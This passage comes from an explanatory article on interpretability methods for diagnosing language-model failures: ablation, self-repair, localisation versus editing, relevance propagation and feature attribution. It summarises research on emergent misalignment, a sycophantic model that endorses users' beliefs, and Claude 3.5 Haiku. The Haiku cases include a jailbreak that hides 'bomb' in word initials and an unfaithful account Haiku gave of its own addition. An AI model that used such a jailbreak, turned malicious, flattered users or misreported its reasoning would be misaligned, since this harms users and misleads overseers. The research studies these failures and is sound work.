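A is the most influential feature in the failing run. Ablating it lowers the margin from 3 to −2, which reverses the error. But A contributes the same amount to both runs, so it explains none of the 6-point difference between their margins. C explains 4 of those points and is absent from the graph of the failing run.

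B is a real shortcut, and an analyst looking for gender bias would probably find it. But ablating B only lowers the margin to 1, so the answer is still "professor". Giving C the value it had in the successful run lowers the margin to −1, which corrects the answer. Ablating C in the successful run raises that run's margin to 1 and produces the error.

Anyone can test this account by editing the text. If it is right, changing "he" to "she" in the failing biography should leave the answer wrong, and describing the ward work in ordinary words should correct it.

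The result depends on the contrast case. If the analyst had compared the failure with a male nurse whose biography mentions neither a degree nor ward work, only the constant and B would contribute to that nurse's margin of −2, and A would explain the whole difference of 5. Both comparisons are sound, but the earlier one addresses why the classifier missed this nurse's ward work, while the new one addresses how a degree affects a nurse's classification. In a real model, unlike in this example, changing B might change what C contributes. The share that each feature explains would then depend on the order of the changes.

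*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in a real model. The paper examines solutions to determinants and integrals by five open models that were correct except for one wrong plus or minus sign. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two late MLP layers pushed towards a minus sign on determinants whether or not a minus was correct. When the model correctly wrote a plus, a layer between them had pushed strongly towards a plus. The model made the error when nothing opposed the push towards a minus.

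The push towards minus therefore resembles A, and the missing opposition resembles C. When Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the "minus" direction from the model's internal state, 11 of 39 wrong minus signs in determinants flipped, but so did 66 of 159 correct ones. None of the 29 correct plus signs flipped. The direction controlled whether the model wrote a minus, but did not distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones.

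### When ablation misses a cause

In the example above, ablation found a feature that did not explain the failure. Ablation can also miss features that do explain a failure. Mueller borrows another case from Hall to show this, an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Because the bottle would still have broken if only one rock were removed, testing one rock at a time suggests that neither mattered.

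Suppose the constant is still −4, and features D and E both feed a later feature that adds 6 to the margin if either of them is active. With both active, the margin is 2. Ablating either one alone leaves it at 2, but ablating both lowers it to −4. If D and E instead added 3 each, ablating either one would lower the margin to −1, so the usual test would detect both. Mueller expected this additive case to be more common in language models, and in 2024 knew of no confirmed example of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

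For the sign errors, removing the sign direction from a single layer had almost no effect in most cases. Removing it from five layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead over the correct sign on determinant problems by 4.25 logits in Llama-3.3-70B and 2.52 in Qwen. Several layers were writing the same sign, so the error usually persisted without any one of them.

The same pattern can arise if later components compensate for an ablation by changing what they do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. For middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

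Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate when a single attention head is removed, across several model families and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution.

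Perhaps 30% of this compensation came from normalisation alone. Removing a head tends to shrink the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger. Attribution graphs hold these denominators fixed, so influence calculated from a graph omits this effect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the response compensating for a disturbed component is always present and grows in proportion to the disturbance, rather than being a backup that switches on when the main component fails. Deleting a component completely gives only one measurement, which fits both accounts, so ablating at several strengths can help tell them apart.

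Two other changes to the usual procedure can uncover hidden causes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components first, then ranks the others by how much the effect of ablating them has grown. Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. This is how one would confirm C's role in the biography example.

Compensation also makes it unclear whether an output should be attributed to the component that acted or to the ones that would have compensated if it were removed. McGrath and colleagues suggest addressing this with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causes, which allows a test to hold other parts of the situation at their actual values. In a language model, this means removing a component while freezing later ones so that they cannot compensate. Freezing suits diagnosis because the failure happened in the intact model.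 For a repair, the test without freezing is more relevant because later components will still be able to compensate in the model people use.

### Where a fact lies and where to edit it

Much work on editing models assumed that finding where a model stores a fact would show where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact by causal tracing, which means adding noise to the words that name the subject, restoring the original values at a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measuring how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a chosen false answer.

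Editing a fact did not work best in the places where tracing had found it. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

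In their interpretation, tracing shows where information about the fact is present on the way to the answer, while whether an edit works depends on where a change can override that information. An edit at one layer may override information that several other layers have added. The experiments covered short factual prompts and two models that are old and small by current standards.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the usefulness of localisation for editing depends on what the method looks for. They agreed that methods based only on effects on the output often did no better than updating the whole model. But they got more durable edits by changing only the MLP layers that look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, before later layers turn it into an answer. When they retrained the edited models on half of the altered facts, about 20% of the lost knowledge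 of the other half returned, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, which relies on effects on the output.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined whether a successful edit shows where in a model a behaviour is located. An earlier study had picked out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where the model represents truthfulness, and had made its answers more truthful by editing those heads. Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at the same heads and found that it worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. The best edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, as did edits at 5 of 24 randomly chosen single heads. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

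*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) found the same gap after planting made-up facts at known places in a model to check the localisation directly. The method ranked the storage site correctly in 17 of 18 pairs, but the site matched the more effective intervention in only 17 of 36 cases, about the rate expected by chance.

Agarwal and colleagues located the sign decision more sharply in Phi-4 than in any other model they studied. But subtracting the sign direction there flipped only 10 of 281 minus signs in wrong solutions, while the same method flipped 21 of 26 on the integrals in Llama-3.3-70B. They had predicted Phi-4's resistance before scoring the new cases, based on how it wrote the sign (redundantly, over about 15 layers, and with very large margins) rather than where it wrote it. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that a weak trial intervention predicts the result of a stronger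 one much better than localisation does.

### When a reliable lever is enough

Someone who needs to stop a failure may reasonably not care why it happens. Dupre la Tour and Mossing picked the 100 features that seemed to contribute most to a model's misaligned responses, relative to its acceptable ones. Many of these features could be used to steer the model away from misalignment without working out how it arose. One feature steered models towards two different misbehaviours, so a feature that strongly affects a behaviour may not be specific to it. Mueller wants fuller causal accounts for understanding how a model will generalise, but accepts that the components that directly affect the output may be enough for editing.

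This is a good argument as long as the lever has been tested on more than the failures it fixes. Ablating A corrects the male nurse's biography, but it also lowers the margin by 5 for everyone whose biography mentions a degree, so a professor with a margin of 4 would be classified as a nurse. The sign direction has the same problem in Llama-3.3-70B, where subtracting it flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants. A lever therefore needs to be tested on cases the model already gets right and on reworded versions of the failures, though it can pass both tests even if nobody has explained the failures.

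Even an intervention that passes its tests gives little guidance about untested inputs. With A removed, the classifier still misses ward work described in unusual words and treats "he" as evidence for "professor". It could again mislabel a male nurse whose biography mentions publications instead of a degree.

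## Comparing a failure with a success

After drawing a graph of a failing run, an analyst can compare it with a successful run. Two methods instead include the comparison in the calculation. Tan and colleagues ask why a model scored a wrong token above one that would have led to a correct answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, ask which features make a bad completion of a prompt more likely than a good one.

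### The gap between two tokens

Suppose a prompt forbids commas and the model is about to write one where "and" would have kept to the rule. The calculation starts from the gap between the two logits at that position:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(contrast token) = *h* · ( *u*(wrong token) − *u*(contrast token) )

Here *h* is the model's final vector at that position, and *u* is the fixed vector whose dot product with *h* is a token's logit. Anything in *h* that raises both logits equally cancels out.

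Tan and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to divide this gap among the model's internal states. The method works backwards from the output, splitting each unit's share of the gap, called its relevance, among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Positive relevance favours the wrong token, and negative relevance favours the contrast token.

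Nonlinear steps need special rules, and *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) sets them out for transformers. It treats attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants, much as circuit tracing does. Its rule for activation functions shows how the method differs from using plain gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each internal quantity. A common activation function, GELU, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of −0.75, the multiplier is 0.23 and the output is −0.17, but the curve is almost flat there, so a slope-based estimate gives the input almost no credit. The propagation rule treats 0.23 as a constant and credits the input with the full −0.17.

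Relevance propagation can estimate the effects of patching much more accurately than plain gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave something to whom. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.956 for relevance propagation and 0.006 for plain gradients. The advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

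Tan and colleagues use a variant called AttnLRP, in which relevance need not add up exactly from layer to layer. One backward pass gives the relevance of every internal state, but not the arrows between them. To get those, they trace each relevant state back to an earlier layer, handling many states in a single pass. They then drop nodes with relevance below 0.01 and, for each pair of layers, keep the largest arrows that together carry 85% of the relevance.

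Each node represents a whole internal state as a single number. This keeps graphs of long prompts manageable, but opposing contributions within a state can cancel out.

### Choosing the tokens

An answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and the method explains only one of them. Tan and colleagues look for the first token where the answer goes wrong. Four language models each propose one, and human annotators check the cases where at least two agree. On the three benchmarks with published figures, two or more proposals fell within three tokens of each other in 87–89% of cases but matched exactly in only 56–74%. The exact position matters because the logit gap is measured at a single token, and a slightly later token may be a consequence of the error.

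Replacing the wrong token with the contrast token must put the answer back on a correct course. Tan and colleagues take the highest-ranked token that does this from the model's ten most likely tokens. If none works, they try the top ten of a larger model, and as a last resort they choose one by hand. The logit gap between the wrong token and the contrast token must also exceed 1, which means the model rated the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Rounding alone can shift a logit difference by about 0.5.

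A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters produced the failures on GAIA2, and one with 0.6 billion produced those on the other benchmarks. Both are far weaker than today's leading models. Most of their failures did not meet the conditions:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | No clear first error | No rescuing token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 0% | 67.3% |
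| GAIA2 | Long agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | 5% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 6.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 43.3% | 36.8% |

The remaining exclusions were mostly answers that never ended or gaps that were too small. The usable shares imply nearly 200 cases, but the paper's detailed appendix analyses cover 57: 21 from IFEval, 17 from MATH and 19 from EvalPlus.

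This filter limits the study to near misses, failures in which changing one token is enough to make the answer right. A model rarely produces a near miss when it has no workable approach to a problem or when it goes wrong gradually over several sentences. The study's conclusions about why models fail therefore apply only to near misses, which were a minority of failures on every benchmark.

### What the heatmaps and graphs explained

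For each usable case, annotators first looked at a heatmap showing the relevance of every token in the text so far. If that gave no clue, they turned to the graph. Each case was therefore clear from the heatmap, clear only from the graph, or clear from neither. Heatmaps were enough in most IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus cases, and in 34 of the 57 cases in the appendix.

The published case counts also give a rough idea of how many failures the heatmap and graph explained together. In a first round of annotation, Tan and colleagues had a failure pattern to classify in 18 of 21 IFEval cases, 12 of 19 EvalPlus cases and 5 of 16 MATH cases. The total, 35 of 56, is hardly more than the heatmaps explained alone. The two totals may come from different rounds of annotation, so the comparison is loose, but it is little evidence that the graphs explained many cases the heatmaps had missed.

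The method would explain about 18% of all failures on IFEval, 13% on MATH and 12% on EvalPlus, if its success rate on usable failures is multiplied by the share of failures that were usable. It did worst on the usable failures from MATH, but its overall result there is no worse than on EvalPlus because a larger share of MATH failures were usable.

The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant tokens. In a set of 20 IFEval cases, it accounted for 70% on its own and another 25% in combination with too much weight on irrelevant tokens. In the comma example, the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against writing a comma. It had clear negative relevance in the 4-billion-parameter model but none in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Too much weight on an irrelevant token was more common in code. In one task, the two numbers could be given in either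 order, so the loop had to start from the smaller one. The model started it from *a*, which the heatmap attributed largely to an earlier "(a" in the text.

Saying that a model gave an instruction "too little weight" can come close to restating the failure, because a model that breaks an instruction must have given it less weight than whatever opposed it. Judging the weight too low requires a standard, which here came mainly from the two annotators. They agreed on the pattern in only 39–58% of cases before discussing their definitions, and in 83% of 24 EvalPlus cases afterwards. Comparing the weight of the same word in a larger model that succeeds, as in the comma example, gives a better standard. The individual judgements are hard to check because Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the code for the study, includes no failure traces.

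Tan and colleagues tested the heatmaps by intervention. In 60 failures, they masked the highest-ranked tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. The test confirms that those tokens supported the error, though the new answer didn't have to be correct. It also leaves the most common diagnosis untested, because deleting other words can't show that the model neglected "commas". A direct test would strengthen the model's internal response to "commas" and check whether the comma disappears.

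The weak results on MATH probably reflect the coarse nodes, each of which is a whole internal state. In one case, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it chose 0 as the next digit when 1 was correct. The graph can show which positions the error came from, but a mistake in calculating a power happens inside the states. In another MATH case, almost all the relevance came from the marker at the start of the text, and very little came from the reasoning. Attention heads often attend to this marker when no other token is relevant to them, so the graph suggests a built-in preference for the wrong token but does not explain where it came from.

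### A case with a gap of 5.25

The best example of a graph adding something comes from a prompt that asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request before answering. The model had already repeated it, so its next token should have been an opening pair of brackets. Instead it wrote "First", a word from the instruction "First repeat the request above". The gap was 5.25, so the model gave "First" about 190 times the probability of the brackets.

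The heatmap showed strong support for both tokens, which left the size of the gap unexplained. In the graph, support from the two sources grew at a similar rate through the early layers. At layer 16, other words about brackets raised the relevance of the brackets in the prompt from 6.72 to 14.0, above that of "First". But "First" contributed more to the final position in total, with large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the brackets made large contributions only at layers 22 and 24.

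The model had strong information about the brackets until late in the computation, so losing track of them doesn't explain the error. It is still unclear why "First" kept contributing. The model may have failed to detect that it had already repeated the request, but nodes without named features can't show this. Removing the contributions of "First" at layers 18, 20 and 23 would at least test whether they caused the error.

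### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues also gave the small model's IFEval failures to Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Most of the gaps turned negative, meaning the larger models preferred the contrast token in those cases. The instruction's total relevance did not favour the contrast token in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones. Where the larger models still failed, relevance was nearly the same at every size. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models improve in the intended way rather than by exploiting spurious cues.

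Part of this result was inevitable, because relevance roughly adds up to the logit gap, so some relevance must turn negative when the gap does. The instruction's contribution to the change is informative, although the rest of the prompt and the answer so far also contributed. The selection also favours the larger models, because it includes only cases that the smallest model got wrong. Cases that the smallest model got right and a larger one got wrong would show whether the shift reverses.

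The same applies to a similar experiment on training. Tan and colleagues collected IFEval failures from an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Think, saved after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and followed them through later versions. The largest shift in relevance came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly in the task description and the answer so far. Relevance on the instruction changed more steadily. Training on preferences between answers pushed all three further towards the contrast token. Reinforcement learning added little, perhaps because most of the selected failures had already disappeared by then.

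### No clear types of failure

If different failures had graphs of different shapes, software could sort them without an expert reading each graph. Tan and colleagues looked for such differences among the 23 cases that heatmaps had not explained. They grouped the cases by how relevance built up over the layers and got clusters of 13, 3 and 7. They then examined whether the relevance came from other words, the marker at the start of the text, or the final position itself.

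Grouping the cases by source matched the first clusters about as well as chance would (an index of −0.004, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance). With so few cases, real types could easily have gone unnoticed. Sorting right answers from wrong ones is easier, and other researchers have trained classifiers on graph shape to do it.

Averages over the 23 cases were more regular. Other words contributed most in the middle layers, and the sharpest changes in relevance usually came between layers 20 and 26 of 28. Tan and colleagues recommend aiming repairs at the last six to eight layers, but where relevance changes does not establish where to make repairs, as Hase and colleagues' results on editing facts showed.

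### Good and bad completions of one prompt

Dupré la Tour and Mossing compare whole completions, so they don't need to find the first wrong token. Their method grew out of research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give bad advice on one narrow subject starts giving malicious answers on others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training. Of the 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. This approach needs two versions of a model, and a feature can become much more active without affecting the behaviour.

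The newer method needs only the misaligned model. The researchers sample several completions of the same prompt and pair one that shows the bad behaviour with one that doesn't. For each completion, they estimate what would happen if a feature had its average value instead of its actual one. Let *p* be the feature's value at some token of the prompt, *p̄* its average over many prompts, and *L* the loss, which is lower when the completion is more probable. The effect of setting the feature to its average is

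effect = *L*(*p̄*) − *L*(*p*)

Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of 2 million features. The loss near *p* is roughly a straight line, however, with a slope *s* that one backward pass gives for all features at once:

*L*(*p̄*) ≈ *L*(*p*) + *s* × (*p̄* − *p*)

Subtracting *L*(*p*) from both sides gives the attribution:

effect ≈ −*s* × (*p* − *p̄*)

Suppose a feature has a value of 3 and an average of 1. If the slope is −0.2 for the bad completion, the feature's attribution is 0.4, so it made that completion more probable. If the slope is 0.1 for the good completion, the attribution is −0.2. The attribution difference is 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs, then rank the features.

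The value *p* is the same for both completions, because they share a prompt and later text cannot change a model's activations on earlier text. The difference is therefore

(*s* for the good completion − *s* for the bad one) × (*p* − *p̄*)

The score compares two continuations from the same internal state, rather than a failing state with a successful one. It can show what made bad completions more likely on this prompt, but not why one sample turned out bad and the next good, since that depends on chance. To learn why the model behaves well on a similar prompt, an analyst would need a different comparison.

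Measuring from the average also lets the method find suppressed features, which attribution graphs leave out. A feature that is less active than usual can get a high score if higher activation would have made the bad completion less probable.

### When the straight line fails

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same between *p* and *p̄*. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the example of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a plateau at each end. On a plateau the slope is almost zero, so the estimate is too, even if moving the feature back to its average would cross the steep part and change the output greatly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that first-order estimates explained only 27% of the variance in measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects.

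Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change, rather than to curvature in the altered component itself. They therefore use the curvature *c* of the whole remaining computation. For a single feature, their reliability score is

reliability score = | ½ × *c* × (*p̄* − *p*)² | / | first-order estimate |

A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. With a curvature of 0.1 in the example above, the extra term is 0.2, the score is 0.5, and the corrected effect on the bad completion is 0.6 instead of 0.4. The calculation takes one more backward pass, so analysts can screen every estimate with little extra compute and correct only the doubtful ones. Zhang and Wang leave SAE features to future work.

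*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence for SAE features, using four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When ablating a single feature changed the output, gradient-based estimates had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on how the feature's activity varied with the output. The gradient-based estimates also matched the effects of gentle steering almost exactly, but with steering at five times a feature's highest observed activity, most were off by more than half the predicted effect. A high attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that strong steering will work, and the two need separate tests.

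### One feature for two misbehaviours

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they compared the steering effects of the top 100 features by attribution difference with those of the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one.

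In both studies, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from the misbehaviour, and their average effect was larger. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' results and is good evidence that attribution is a better way to find features that can steer a model.

The same feature came first in both rankings. It also increased both misbehaviours in a well-behaved model more than any other tested feature did, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The words most closely tied to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political argument. Steering with it makes a model's answers aggressive and extreme, so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature.

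This feature plausibly plays some part in both explanations. It ranked highly on completions that the misaligned models produced before any steering, so the evidence isn't limited to the effects of artificially amplifying it. But something else must explain why one model became malicious while the other agreed too readily with its users. The method ranks features without mapping the causal links between them, so it doesn't show what activates the provocative feature or what determines which behaviour it leads to.

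The ranking may also partly reflect tone. If bad completions tend to be more dramatic than good ones, a feature for dramatic language will score highly even if it has little to do with the misbehaviour. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a search for features that separate good from bad mathematical reasoning. Much of the separation came from whether the answer was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. Comparing pairs of equally calm completions, one harmful and one harmless, would test whether the provocative feature keeps its rank.

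Wang and colleagues' results show that a feature can strongly affect a model without reproducing the full behaviour it seems to explain. Their strongest feature, which they call the "toxic persona", led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts in 54% of tests but never caused it to make factual errors. The models trained on bad advice made factual errors in 61–92% of tests. No single feature reproduced the full range of any trained model's misbehaviour, and they suggest that explaining it may require studying circuits.

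OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that bad-advice training also suppressed a feature associated with the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But many of the suppressed features that worked best for repair caused little misalignment when the researchers turned them down in the original model. Suppressing the toxic persona feature also reduces misalignment, so a successful repair through either feature doesn't show how much each contributed to the original problem.

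## Case studies of hallucination, arithmetic and invented reasoning

The best-known case studies with attribution graphs concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Haiku answered prompts ranging from rhyming couplets to medical questions. On some of these prompts, Haiku made up a fact, misdescribed how it had added two numbers, or worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

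The published cases are successes selected from a larger number of attempts. The researchers roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their examples existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some context, and acknowledge that the limits of their tools biased the sample. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions. They also tried to settle on each case before running those experiments, so that cases were not selected for good experimental results.

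### A false answer about a familiar name

Without chat formatting, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is invented, but the guess is reasonable as a continuation of text because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. In a chat, Haiku instead produces an apology for having no record of a sports figure with that name. Training it as an assistant must have added something that prevents the guess.

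The graph for the start of the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features for sports raise the logits of various sports. The other, stronger path runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so Haiku's default in a chat is to decline. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

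Something must therefore turn the "can't answer" features off when Haiku does have an answer, as it does for Michael Jordan. An ordinary graph of the Jordan prompt would not show this suppression. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chat format adds 5 to the input of a "can't answer" feature and an unfamiliar name adds 3. For Batkin the total is 8, so the feature is active. For Jordan the 3 disappears and a "known name" feature subtracts 7, leaving −2. The threshold turns this into 0, so the feature contributes nothing to the output. The graph therefore omits the feature, along with the subtraction that allowed Haiku to answer.

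By comparing the two prompts, the researchers found the missing "can't answer" features, which are active on the Batkin prompt and inactive or weaker on the Jordan prompt. They then traced the inputs to these features on the Jordan prompt. They found that features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which have negative arrows to the "can't answer" features. Ferrando and colleagues had already used SAEs to find features for known and unknown entities that affect whether a model declines to answer. The Haiku study added the connections between such features.

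It also applied them to a hallucination that nobody had induced. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's own authors, it said that it could not confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Interventions mostly supported the account:

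| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Turn up "known answer" features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, including chess |
| Jordan's sport | Turn down "known answer" features | It sometimes answers with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Turn up "unknown name" features | It does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Turn up "known answer" features | It makes up an answer |
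| A paper by Karpathy | Turn down "known answer" and "known entity" features | It eventually declines |

Under this diagnosis, Haiku relies on a shortcut that treats a familiar name as a sign that it has learned the answer. The shortcut usually works, but it fails when someone is famous and the model has not learned the particular fact. The diagnosis predicts that Haiku will invent more papers for well-known people than for obscure ones, even when it has learned equally little about either group's papers. The Karpathy and Batson examples fit this prediction, but they are only one pair.

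The failed intervention in the table suggests that the circuit is incomplete, as does the fact that the successful interventions had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity. It is also unclear how Haiku judges whether it knows an answer, as opposed to whether it recognises a name. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the circuits making this judgement may be separate from those that retrieve the answer.

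Other models may hallucinate for a different reason. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that lacked an answer or the information needed to find one. Before the model writes anything, they calculate

margin = highest logit of any token that starts an answer − highest logit of any token that starts an admission of ignorance

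The margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, meaning the model was set to answer them. In every model, the margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so some information about answerability had reached the output, but it did not always prevent an answer. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small set of attention heads and MLP layers, typically about 5% of the total. Components in earlier layers built up the tendency to answer, and later ones reduced it, but often not enough.

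In Haiku, by contrast, declining is the default and recognition suppresses it. Both accounts can be true, because the questions and models differ and studying whole layers doesn't show which piece of information suppresses which. Weakness in the components that favour declining also can't fully explain why the open models answer unanswerable questions, since amplifying those components, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the number they answered.

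### A refusal that did not happen

Comparing prompts works only if the analyst can think of a suitable second prompt. In their joint report with other organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath list as an open problem that a graph explains why a model behaved as it did on a prompt, but not why it didn't behave differently.

This problem arose in the Haiku study's analysis of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply, and stopped only after its first sentence. Graphs for the words just after "BOMB" showed copying and grammar but no path towards refusing, and they did not explain why that path was missing.

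The researchers compared this with a plain request, which Haiku refuses. In that case, features for making a bomb activate features for harmful requests. In the jailbreak, the bomb-making features stayed inactive until Haiku had written "To make a bomb". When the researchers turned on one of these features at the word "BOMB", at ten times the activity it later reached naturally, Haiku could refuse immediately. Turning up general features for the word "bomb" never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. Haiku therefore probably failed to connect the word with the user's request to make a bomb. That connection depends on attention, and the graph of the failure alone could not have revealed that it was missing.

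### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers 95 to "calc: 36+59=". Its graph has two main routes to the answer. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the final digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature that combines them, and then to one for sums that end in 5. The combining features act like entries in a memorised addition table. The estimate and the final digit together give 95.

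Interventions support the division into two routes. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, Haiku output 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, but Haiku output 91, so the details are less certain than the division itself.

A lookup table may sound like a substitute for real addition, but units of this kind need some intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers directly receives a contribution *g*(*x*) from the first and *h*(*y*) from the second. Its inputs for four sums are then related:

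[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)]

If a feature with a threshold of zero is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single feature can therefore pick out sums of 5 in one step.

Haiku also uses the same table entries in different contexts. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a reference list where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the final digits to add are 9 and 6. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

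Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, nevertheless class the addition case as a "latent shortcut". That fits a broad sense of the word, in which a shortcut is any route that skips the textbook procedure. It does not fit the narrower sense that matters for diagnosis, because the sizes and final digits of the two numbers are directly relevant to their sum. If the estimate of the sum is off by less than five, the final digit always identifies the right answer. Haiku's graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas has a better candidate for a shortcut. Besides the path through Texas, it has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", which skip the step of identifying the state.

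In the arithmetic case, the error is in Haiku's explanation. When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that same conversation and found the same features as before. According to them, Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately. Barez and colleagues consider such an account "lossy, not false", but besides leaving things out, Haiku's explanation reports a carrying step for which the researchers found no counterpart.

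The difference between these methods would matter when debugging wrong sums. Either method can give an answer that is off by exactly ten. With carrying, this should happen only when the final digits add up to ten or more, whereas with an estimate of size it could happen for other sums as well. A list of Haiku's errors would therefore help show which method it uses.

The graph's description may depend partly on the tool. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's report cites other researchers' evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Transcoders can break such a shape into many features, which would then look like entries in a lookup table. The report also compares a graph to an execution trace, since it records how a model computed one sum, not how the model adds in general.

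### A calculation that starts from the answer

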